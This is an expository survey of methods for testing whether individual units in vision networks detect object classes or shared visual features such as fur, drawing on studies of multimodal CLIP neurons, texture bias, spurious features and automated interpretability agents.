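All three results could be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a tenth of the retriever photographs activate the unit at 100 and the rest not at all, while every monitor photograph activates it at 15. The retrievers have the highest single activation, but their average is only 10, so "monitor" has the higher index. Flat-coated retrievers and many monitors are glossy and black, so the unit might respond to dark, shiny surfaces, though nobody seems to have tested this.

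### Descriptions from vision-language models

Models that process both images and text can now write or check descriptions for thousands of units. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way to study neurons that recur in separately trained models.

To find matching neurons, the researchers ran the same images through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was the other's closest match. For vision models, they compared a model that generates images with one that analyses them. Untrained models produced few matches, and the number of matches did not grow systematically with model size.

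They explain the growth in trained models by competition for neurons. If the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), and only the more important features get a neuron largely to themselves, then the number of such neurons grows as N^(1/β), where N is the total number of neurons. The exponents they measured, between about 0.5 and 0.7, correspond to β between 1.4 and 2. The explanation also predicts that the shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay mixed, and GPT-5.4's judgments fit this prediction. DINOv3, a family of vision models, did not show the growth in shared neurons, possibly because its training restricts how its internal activations develop.

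Some of the matched models, such as DINOv2, learn without class labels, so a neuron that recurs in them cannot be a product of class labels. It could still respond to dogs as a group, because pictures of dogs resemble each other.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each neuron's top 20 images, along with maps of where the neuron was active. They told it to count any shared texture, colour, shape, part or category as a single feature. The share of "yes" answers fell as they showed it more images. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the judgment depends on the level of detail, since a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" is the feature and two if each species is a separate feature.

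They also checked whether GPT-5.4 could predict a neuron's behaviour. For each of 500 neurons, they gave it ten more images without maps, five that came next in the neuron's ranking and five chosen at random from the lower half. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified 70% of the activating ones. This is good evidence that its descriptions contain real information. But the test could not distinguish a class from a feature its members share, because the descriptions "dogs" and "fur" would both lead GPT-5.4 to choose a furry dog over a random image from the lower half.

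People still do some of this work by hand. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports annotations of about 6,600 features from three vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small square patches. The features are directions in activation space, each active on few inputs, and a second network called a sparse autoencoder learns them. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons, and this held in every layer. The researchers annotated the features manually because automatic labels from models such as CLIP depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance and can miss subtle ones.

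As in convolutional networks, the features progressed from colours and lines in early layers to parts and objects in later ones. One middle-layer feature was active on the foreheads of many animals, a part that many classes share. Other middle-layer features were much harder to name, such as one for the narrow space between two objects.

A name that fits a unit's top images can also describe images that don't activate it. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners that lined up with the grid of patches, but not to the same corners when they fell across several patches. Its top images alone would not reveal this, because they contain only corners that activated it.

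## Unseen images, unseen classes and other datasets

A name based on a unit's top images is a guess about how the unit will respond to other images. Researchers have tested such guesses on three kinds of unseen input. The table gives an example of each for a unit that prefers five furry dog breeds.

| Unseen input | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the same classes | more photographs of the five breeds | whether the preference was a chance result |
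| New classes | alpacas, which are furry but not an ImageNet class | whether fur is enough to activate the unit |
| New kinds of image | drawings of the five breeds | whether the unit needs something that photographs of these dogs usually contain |

### New images of the same classes

New photographs of the five breeds help rule out preferences that appeared by chance, but they cannot separate the class hypothesis from the feature hypothesis, because the new dogs will be as furry as the old ones. A search of thousands of units will find some preferences by chance. A layer of 4,096 units and a list of 1,000 classes make about 4.1 million pairs. Even if no unit preferred any class, about 4,100 of these pairs would pass a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Retesting those 4,100 pairs on new images would leave about four.

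One dispute of this kind concerns units that seemed to respond to numbers. Nasr and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in ImageNet, then showed it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots. The pictures came in three sets, which varied the size, spacing and shape of the dots in different ways. They called a unit number-selective if its activation depended significantly on the number of dots, but not on the set or the interaction between number and set. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

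Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more pictures. The original test used seven for each combination of number and set. With 20, only about 2% of the units passed, and with 80 none did. When they ran the original test on a network with random weights, 12.8% of its units passed. They concluded that the number units were an artifact of the small sample.

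But chance alone cannot explain the original figure of 3,601 units. Nasr and colleagues used a cut-off of p < 0.01, so if no unit depended on number, only about 1% of them, or 376, should have seemed to. The other requirement, that the test find no effect of the set, probably matters more, because small tests miss weak effects. Many of the 3,601 units may have responded to another feature that tends to increase with number, such as the total length of the dots' outlines, and been mistaken for number detectors until larger tests could distinguish the two.

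A preference can also carry over to new images without being learned. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and found about 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in its last convolutional layer, counting each position in a channel's map as a unit. By chance, at most about 43 units would have passed their cut-off. The face-selective units also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, including 50 computer-generated faces. Scrambled faces, and images that kept only a face's texture, activated them no more than other objects did, so the units seem to depend on the arrangement of a whole face.

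### New classes

A network cannot learn to detect a class whose members it has never seen. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) relied on this fact to study face-selective channels in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*. They used a face-detection program and two human raters to remove every ImageNet picture that showed a human, primate or cartoon face, then trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures from 736 classes.

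Xu and colleagues showed this network and a normal AlexNet pictures of faces and of 204 kinds of object. They called a channel face-selective if faces activated it significantly more than the next-highest category did.

| | Normal AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 4 | 2 |
| Activation for faces divided by activation for the runner-up | 3.63 (1.43 to 6.66) | 1.29 (1.22 to 1.36) |
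| Weaker response to upside-down faces | yes | no |

Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two such channels. These channels also responded more to faces than to objects in a separate set of pictures, so the preference is repeatable. But any unseen category might have one or two channels that weakly prefer it, because every channel has some top category. If all 205 categories were equally likely to be the top one, each would come first in about 1.25 of the 256 channels on average.

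ImageNet has no "face" class either, so the normal AlexNet was trained on faces only in pictures with other labels. Yet one of its channels responded almost seven times as strongly to faces as to anything else. A strong preference for a category therefore does not prove that the network learned that category as a class.

Pictures of objects that happen to look like faces contain face-like features but don't belong to the face class. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) used such pictures to test five networks trained to recognise objects and then to tell faces from objects. In the last layer, 10–20% of the units responded more strongly to faces. The study concluded from tests with the face-like objects and upside-down faces that the networks had become sensitive to the arrangement of an upright face. That conclusion applies to whole networks,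 but individual units could still differ in whether they respond to a face-like object.

Researchers studying a vision transformer first have to decide what to count as a unit. *IRIS* (2026), which measures how these networks respond to the orientation of a pattern, compares single coordinates of the network's internal state, neurons in its fully connected layers, and sparse autoencoder features. It relies mainly on the autoencoder features because they come closest to having a single meaning.

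Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked at features that respond to several ImageNet classes in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They asked whether these classes form a complete group in WordNet, a dictionary that sorts nouns into groups and subgroups. Their measure is

coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of ImageNet classes in the smallest WordNet group that contains them all)

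A feature that is active for killer whales and grey whales, the only whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. A single exception can lower coverage sharply. A feature that is active for all five classes of sharks and rays also has a coverage of 1, but if it is active for killer whales too, the smallest group containing all six classes is the vertebrates. That group has a few hundred classes, so coverage falls to about 0.02.

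Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 sparse features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original coordinates. So complete groups are rare, about one feature in a thousand, but much more common than chance would produce. They were more common in later layers, which fits an earlier result. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that neurons for objects and living things are scarce in the early layers of vision transformers and dominate the late ones.

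One late layer had separate features for whales and for sharks and rays. A feature that responded to blue water should have been active for both groups, so water is an unlikely explanation. Body shape is harder to rule out, because members of a biological group tend to look alike. Olson and colleagues did not hold out any classes, but their method could easily be adapted to do so. A researcher could name a feature using only four of the five shark and ray classes, then predict its response to the fifth.

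### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

Researchers can also keep the classes the same and change how their members look. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained networks to name both the object in a picture and the angle it was seen from. One of their datasets has 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angles. They left some of the 25 combinations of model and angle out of training. For example, a network might be trained on pictures of a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, but never a Thunderbird from the side.

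For each unit, they calculated its average activation for every combination and scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1. Category selectivity is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues. The other two scores are

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activation across angles, for the unit's preferred category)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.9 for Thunderbirds seen from any angle and 0.1 for all other cars. A second unit is the same, except that its activation for Thunderbirds seen from the side is 0.1.

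| | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for Thunderbirds from all five angles | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Active for Thunderbirds from four angles | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

Selectivity hardly changes, but invariance drops sharply. The second unit might be detecting something hidden from the side, such as the grille. A high invariance score is weaker evidence for the class hypothesis, because some features, such as roof shape, may be visible from every angle.

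Madan and colleagues called a unit a category unit if it was more selective for category than for angle, and an angle unit otherwise. When one set of layers had to learn both tasks, about half the units in the last convolutional layer were of each type. This split doesn't show that the units were strongly selective, because the rule gives every unit one of the two labels, even if it is barely selective for either.

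When the researchers trained networks on more combinations without adding images, the median specialisation score and the accuracy on held-out combinations both rose. Networks with separate layers for the two tasks did better on both measures. This suggests that training on more varied views makes units follow the category more consistently, but the researchers did not change specialisation directly to test whether it improves accuracy.

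### Digits in the wrong colour

In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) made a feature, colour, coincide completely with class, and then separated the two. They gave each digit in MNIST its own colour, so that every 5 was pink and every 0 was green, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. They then swapped the colours among the digits and looked again at the 50 units in the last hidden layer.

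With the original colours, units 2 and 34 seemed to detect the same thing because pink 5s activated both most strongly, and testing more pink 5s could not have revealed a difference. After the colours were swapped, unit 2 still responded most strongly to the shape of a 5, but unit 34 responded most strongly to whichever digit was now pink.

Sarkar and colleagues also compared each unit's highest activation on the new images with its highest on the original ones. The new maximum was 71.3% of the original for unit 2, 83.5% for unit 34 and 91% for unit 4, which had preferred green 0s and also turned out to respond to colour. Unit 2 is mainly a shape detector, but its lower ratio suggests that it also responded somewhat to pink. The ratio is a rough guide because it depends on only one image from each dataset.

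Another unit responded most strongly to dark yellow. Its activation reached 83.6% of its original maximum when that colour moved to a different digit, but only 23.4% when all the digits had new colours. This is good evidence that the unit depends on the colour, since every digit shape was still present.

*Deephys* also has two scores for summarising a whole layer. One, the novelty score, is the drop in a unit's highest class average from the original data to the new data. The other is

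spurious score = 1 − |ρ|

where ρ is the rank correlation between the unit's average activations for the classes in the two datasets. Swapping the colours produced low novelty and high spurious scores, because the units still found their colours but on different digits. Entirely new colours produced high novelty scores. The spurious score has a flaw, however. If a unit's ranking of the classes reverses completely, ρ is −1 and the score is 0, the same as for a unit that has not changed at all.

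The results for photographs are harder to interpret, because a new dataset changes many features at once. Sarkar and colleagues compared how units in ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet, responded to photographs and to the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. A unit for ancient buildings reached 86.6% of its usual maximum on drawings, and a unit for animals in water reached 61.4%. They concluded that both units are insensitive to colour. The second unit's lower figure could also mean that it responds partly to the water, which drawings of animals often leave out.

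Unit 243 in the same study responded most strongly to photographs of honeycombs. It was also among the most active units for a drawing of a football and a painting-style picture of a bottle cap, both of which the network classified as "honeycomb". The unit may be responding to a repeating pattern of small cells. But Sarkar and colleagues picked these two images because the network had misclassified them, so they provide little evidence of how often other patterned objects activate the unit.

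On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs of the usual kind, both scores were low, so most units kept their preferences. A transformer with some convolutional layers had similar scores to ResNet-18, but every unit the researchers looked at seemed to respond to more than one thing.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

Some units respond to the same subject in forms that look nothing alike. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied several versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Unit 244, near the end of one version, responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider". They compare it with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of human faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

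No single colour, texture or outline could explain unit 244, because the written word shares none of these with a photograph of a spider. The unit doesn't fit a narrow class either, since it responds to both an animal and a fictional character. Other units also respond to related subjects. One for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama, though less strongly. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics, which seems a better description than "class" or "visual feature".

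They examined one unit, for Donald Trump, in more detail by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This figure measures precision at a very high threshold, not recall. Weaker activations often came from people around him, such as Mike Pence.

Many units in CLIP are this easy to interpret, but not all. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. They also found that CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit.

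Drawings and written words are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP's training images came from the internet and included plenty of both. Unit 244 may combine several separate detectors, one for the costume and another for the letters, because captions mentioned spiders with both. To test whether a unit generalizes to an unseen form, researchers would have to exclude that form from training.

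Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whole CLIP models on sketches of classes that had not appeared as sketches in training. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, and 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches. Adding sketches of the test classes raised it to 44.3%. The added styles also increased the overlap between the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most for photographs and for sketches of the same class, but only by about four percentage points. So some features extend to an unseen style, and varied training helps modestly.

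### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A unit's response to strange images might reveal nothing about its normal role. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which the images generated to activate a unit showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the unit's behaviour on natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process generated images very differently from natural ones.

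Real drawings can cause the same problem. One of the CLIP models that Kempf and colleagues trained correctly classified 46.2% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 0.7% of doodles from other classes. They found that doodles shared fewer of the neurons that contributed most to the model's decisions with other styles than those styles shared with each other. A unit that is active for photographs of dogs but not for doodles of them could therefore still be a good dog detector for photographs, while other units respond to doodles.

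This is a serious objection to some tests, but it cannot apply to all unfamiliar inputs. If the class and the feature always occur together in familiar inputs, someone who cares only about those inputs has no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The disagreement is about how far test inputs should differ from the training data.

Test images can often stay close to the training data. In the experiments by Madan and colleagues, every car model and every angle had appeared in training, and only the combination was new. A photograph of a clipped poodle shows an unusual dog, but it is still an ordinary photograph, and a network is more likely to process it in the usual way than it would a doodle.

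A response is also easier to interpret than a lack of response. Unit 34 responded to a different digit in pink, so it did not need the shape of a 5. But if a fur unit does not respond to a pencil drawing of a terrier, the drawing may lack fur, or earlier layers may have failed to detect fur drawn in pencil. Checking whether units for other features, such as ears or eyes, respond to the drawing would help distinguish these explanations.

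Unusual responses can also affect a model's output, because later layers use them. OpenAI describes a CLIP unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog can make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Someone who knew only that the unit responds to photographs of piggy banks would not have predicted this mistake.

### A test procedure

The following procedure would test whether a unit detects five furry dog breeds or fur.

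1. Use one set of images to find the unit, state both hypotheses and fix the threshold above which the unit counts as active. Keep that threshold for all later images.
2. Write down how often the unit should be active for each kind of test image under each hypothesis. Include a class detector that sometimes responds to animals resembling its class.
3. Choose the test classes by whether they have fur, without looking at how the unit responds to them. Alpacas and Angora goats are useful because people shear them, which provides furry and nearly furless animals of the same species. Clipped dogs of the five breeds are also needed.
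4. Match the groups in other respects. Baek and colleagues controlled brightness, contrast and the size and position of the object. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* did the same for nine classes of object and also controlled how similar the images within each class were. Researchers should not match the amount of fine texture, though, because that could remove the very difference they want to test.
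5. Report recall and the false alarm rate for both hypotheses, along with the results for each group.

Photographs of many species, with a few of each, make a better test than many photographs of one species, which may all activate the unit for the same irrelevant reason.

Image generators can supply some of the test images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a concept for a neuron and then checks whether generated images of the concept activate it. For a network trained on scenes, the proposed concepts scored 84.4% on the paper's activation measure, compared with 56.9% for the better of two earlier methods. For a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's usual output, the score was 75.5%. But a generator asked for "a dog" will usually draw a furry one, so this check would accept both "dog" and "fur". To tell the two apart, a researcher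 would also have to generate images of clipped dogs and of other furry animals, such as woolly alpacas.

Suppose the researcher tests 200 images of each kind and gets these results:

| Images | Unit active |
|---|---|
| The five breeds, with fur | 180 (90%) |
| The five breeds, clipped | 50 (25%) |
| Other species, with fur | 130 (65%) |
| The same other species, shorn | 10 (5%) |

The class hypothesis counts the top two rows as correct responses, while the feature hypothesis counts the two rows with fur.

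| | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five breeds | 57.5% | 35% | 22.5 points |
| Fur | 77.5% | 15% | 62.5 points |

Fur is clearly the better description. Only 65 of the original 6,500 photographs of these breeds show clipped dogs, so on the full set the unit would have had a recall of 89% for the breeds and 90% for fur.

The unit is active for 65% of furry animals of other species but only 5% of shorn ones, which is hard to explain unless the unit responds to fur. A dog detector might respond to alpacas because they have four legs and a snout, but shearing removes neither, so it should respond almost as often to shorn ones. The unit is still active for 25% of clipped dogs, perhaps because it also responds to something else about these breeds, or because clipping left fur on their ears and tails.

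## Images altered to separate class from feature

Researchers can edit one property of a photograph and keep the rest, so that any change in a unit's activation should come from the edit. Separate photographs of a shorn alpaca and a woolly one usually differ in more than the wool, because they show different animals in different places. Researchers have given a cat the skin of an elephant, filled whole images with a texture so that no object remains, reduced objects to black silhouettes, put dogs in front of unusual backgrounds and covered single parts of a picture with noise.

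### Editing a furry dog

For the unit that prefers five furry dog breeds, the most useful edits would be these:

| Image | If the unit detects the breeds | If it detects the breeds, with spillover | If it detects fur | If it needs both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original dog | active | active | active | active |
| the same dog, shaved | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| fur alone, filling the image | inactive | sometimes active | active | inactive |
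| a cushion covered in the same fur | inactive | sometimes active | active | inactive |

The last two rows list the same predictions, but their images have different weaknesses. An image filled with fur has no outline or background, so it resembles almost nothing in the training set. An image of a furry cushion can look like an ordinary photograph, but the cushion's rounded shape might resemble a sleeping dog. If the unit responds to both images, neither the unfamiliarity of the first nor the shape in the second is likely to explain the responses.

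Adding a smooth version of the cushion allows a researcher to measure how much fur and dogs each contribute. Suppose the unit has these average activations:

| | With fur | Without fur |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 12 |
| Cushion | 27 | 2 |

Fur adds 28 to the activation for a dog and 25 to the activation for a cushion. Replacing the cushion with a dog adds only 13 when both have fur and 10 when neither does. This unit responds mainly to fur, and a little to something else about dogs. A unit that required both would have a high activation only for the furry dog.

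ReLU can distort this comparison. Suppose fur adds 25 to a unit's sum, a dog adds 15 and the bias is −20. The sums are then 20 for the furry dog, −5 for the shaved dog, 5 for the furry cushion and −20 for the smooth cushion. ReLU turns them into 20, 0, 5 and 0. Fur seems to add 20 to a dog but only 5 to a cushion, as if a strong response required both, although it adds 25 to the sum each time. Recording the sums before ReLU avoids this mistake.

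### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known edited images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. They chose only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

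They then combined the two sets by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match the layout of one picture and the overall statistics of another. The result might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded the 80 with matching categories from the analysis.

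Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = (shape decisions) / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. But networks often fail on images unlike their training data, so Geirhos and colleagues relied mainly on the conflict images, which look more natural.

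Their training experiment suggests that the texture bias comes largely from the data. They replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of random paintings and trained ResNet-50 on the result, and its shape bias rose to 81%. A similar network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide had the right answer among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted pictures when it was trained and tested on those. This is good evidence that repainting removes much of the useful local detail.

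One problem with the shape bias score is that it ignores every image that a network assigned to neither the shape's category nor the texture's. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. They found that convolutional networks choosing from all their usual labels named the shape of these images only 4% of the time and the texture 21%.

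The images also favour texture, because style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised networks' shape bias, even though the objects' shapes stayed the same. Some textures also contain shapes. For the bottle texture, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many bottles side by side, so a network could choose "bottle" by recognising one of the small bottles.

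The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers instead cut silhouettes out of texture photographs, leaving the background white. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly separate.

### Suppressing one property at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise some of the same objections. They add that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged those people to pay attention to shape.

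Burgert and colleagues measured what happens when an image loses one property, without adding a conflicting one. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, and to disrupt the shapes of parts they used a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

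| | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on the shapes of parts, not on texture, and that modern training can greatly reduce this dependence.

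The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks, because the edits were not equally strong. The researchers measured that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen further after shuffling simply because shuffling removed more. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same edited images. The standard ResNet-50 clearly performs much worse than people do on images with shuffled parts.

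The two studies also measure different things, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet still recognise most objects when their texture is faint. Kim and colleagues tried to measure separately how much networks use each property. They used new images of ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These networks can evidently use both properties, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different categories.

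These studies, like the mask-swapping experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, tested whole networks, so they do not show what a particular unit detects. To test a unit that prefers elephants, a researcher would need to record its activation for a cat with elephant skin and for an elephant's outline filled with cat fur.

### How many units encode shape?

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, examined hidden units. They used style transfer to give each photograph of a single object five different textures. This produced shape pairs, in which the same photograph appears in two textures, and texture pairs, in which photographs from two different categories have the same texture.

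For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its activations for the two images across many pairs. A unit that responds only to texture should have similar activations for both images in a texture pair but unrelated activations in a shape pair. The method comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. It adds up all the units' correlations for a property to get a score s, then divides the layer's N units among the properties:

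units for shape = N × exp(s_shape) / [exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_other)]

Here s_other is fixed at N, the highest score possible, and covers everything except shape and texture. Islam and colleagues report these estimates for the last layer before the output, which has 2,048 units:

| Network | Shape | Texture | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
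| ResNet-50, trained on repainted ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| ResNet-50 limited to patches 9 pixels wide | 276 | 841 | 931 |

As expected, training on repainted images raised the estimate for shape, and limiting the network to small patches lowered it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, shape's share of the units rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the fifth, while texture's share fell from 42.2% to 33.8%.

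But the figures don't show how many units are specialised for shape or texture. Suppose that in one layer every unit has a correlation of 0.5 for shape pairs and 0.5 for texture pairs. In another layer, half the units have a correlation of 1 for shape pairs and 0 for texture pairs, and the other half have the reverse. Both layers have the same total scores and therefore the same estimates, but only the second has specialised units.

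The scale is also uncertain. As written, the formula would produce 349 shape units only if the average correlation for shape pairs were above 0.999, so the researchers presumably rescaled the scores first. Islam and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers depend on such settings and recommend using them to compare networks. This matters because the network limited to tiny patches cannot detect the outline of a whole object, yet its shape estimate is still 79% of the ordinary network's.

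The bigger problem for separating class from feature is that both images in a shape pair show the same object. They share its category, position and size as well as its outline, so a unit that responded to dogs of any shape would count towards shape. Pairing a standing dog with a curled-up dog in another texture would separate category from shape. Texture pairs probably share colours too, because style transfer usually copies them.

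A unit's role may also vary from image to image. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that the strongest activations in a layer mainly carry information about structure, while the weaker ones mainly carry texture. Since different images activate different units strongly, the same unit could carry structure in one image and texture in another. Units would then not divide neatly into shape units and texture units, although visualisation has found some that look like clear texture detectors.

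### Objects and what accompanies them

A unit may also respond to something next to the object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for such units in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because units in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. They measured how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to a class:

importance = (average activation for images the network assigns to the class) × (weight from the unit to the class's output)

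Researchers chose the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five online workers saw the five images from the class that activated the unit most, with heat maps showing where it was active. They also saw versions of these images altered by a program to increase the activation. The altered images can help when a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered image emphasised the wires.

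The workers decided whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority chose the main object for 1,000 class-unit pairs, which Singla and Feizi call "core", and something else for 160, which they call "spurious". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. For 357 classes, at least one of the five units was spurious, and for 15 classes all five were.

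One spurious unit, which responded to tree branches, was important for both titis (monkeys) and juncos (birds). Someone who knew only its preferred classes might have called it polysemantic.

Workers judged only five images per pair, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the workers' answers held for more images. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 images of the class that activated the unit most and showed new workers the top five and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs (95%), most workers said the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups. The 65 images are only about 5% of each class's training images.

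Singla and Feizi then added random noise to the region of each image that the heat map highlighted, with more noise where the unit was more active. They decided against painting the region black, because networks have not learned to handle black patches and might fail for that reason alone.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The network seems to depend heavily on the surroundings for this class. Across many classes, noise in core and spurious regions had similar effects on all four ordinary networks tested.

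This noise test measures the accuracy of a different network, not the activation of the unit that produced the heat map. To test directly whether that unit responds to water, a researcher would need to record its activation when noise covers the water in a picture of a duck, and again after adding water to a picture with no duck.

The labels "core" and "spurious" do not separate class from feature either. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object, so workers would probably label a unit that responds to fur as core for a furry breed. Its heat map would cover the dog, as would the heat map of a unit that responds to dogs. Their method can rule out lawns and collars as what a unit responds to, but telling whether it responds to dogs or to fur requires editing the dog in the image.

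### Automated editing

Making such edits by hand for thousands of units would take too long. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that automates the work. It uses GPT-4V, a model that processes text and images, to write and run small programs. MAIA usually starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most and proposes what they have in common. It then tests the proposal by generating new images or editing existing ones, records the activations and revises its description. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one experiment in which adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased a unit's activation.

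It is hard to check such descriptions, because nobody knows for certain what a real unit detects. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore built 85 artificial units from existing programs that find and outline whatever object a user names. Each artificial unit's activation was the program's confidence that its target was present. There were three kinds of unit:

| Kind of artificial unit | Example of what activates it |
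|---|---|
| single concept | stripes |
| either of two concepts | trains or musical instruments |
| one concept, only if another is present | a dog, but only with a leash |

The top images for a unit of the third kind would all show dogs with leashes, as would those for a leash detector. Editing the images to remove the dog from some and the leash from others would distinguish the two units.

Human judges saw each unit's true target and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the target better. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, and to one from MILAN, an earlier system that only describes top images, in 73%. They preferred the expert's description to MILAN's in 83%. The experts could run the same experiments as MAIA but described only a quarter of the units.

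These results show that experiments help, but a better description can still include a feature the unit doesn't require. In one example, the true target was "tail" and the two descriptions were "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it wrongly suggests that the tail has to be fluffy. A stricter test would use two artificial units, one for dogs and one for fur, and give MAIA starting images in which every dog is furry and nothing else is. MAIA would then have to edit the images to tell the two units apart.

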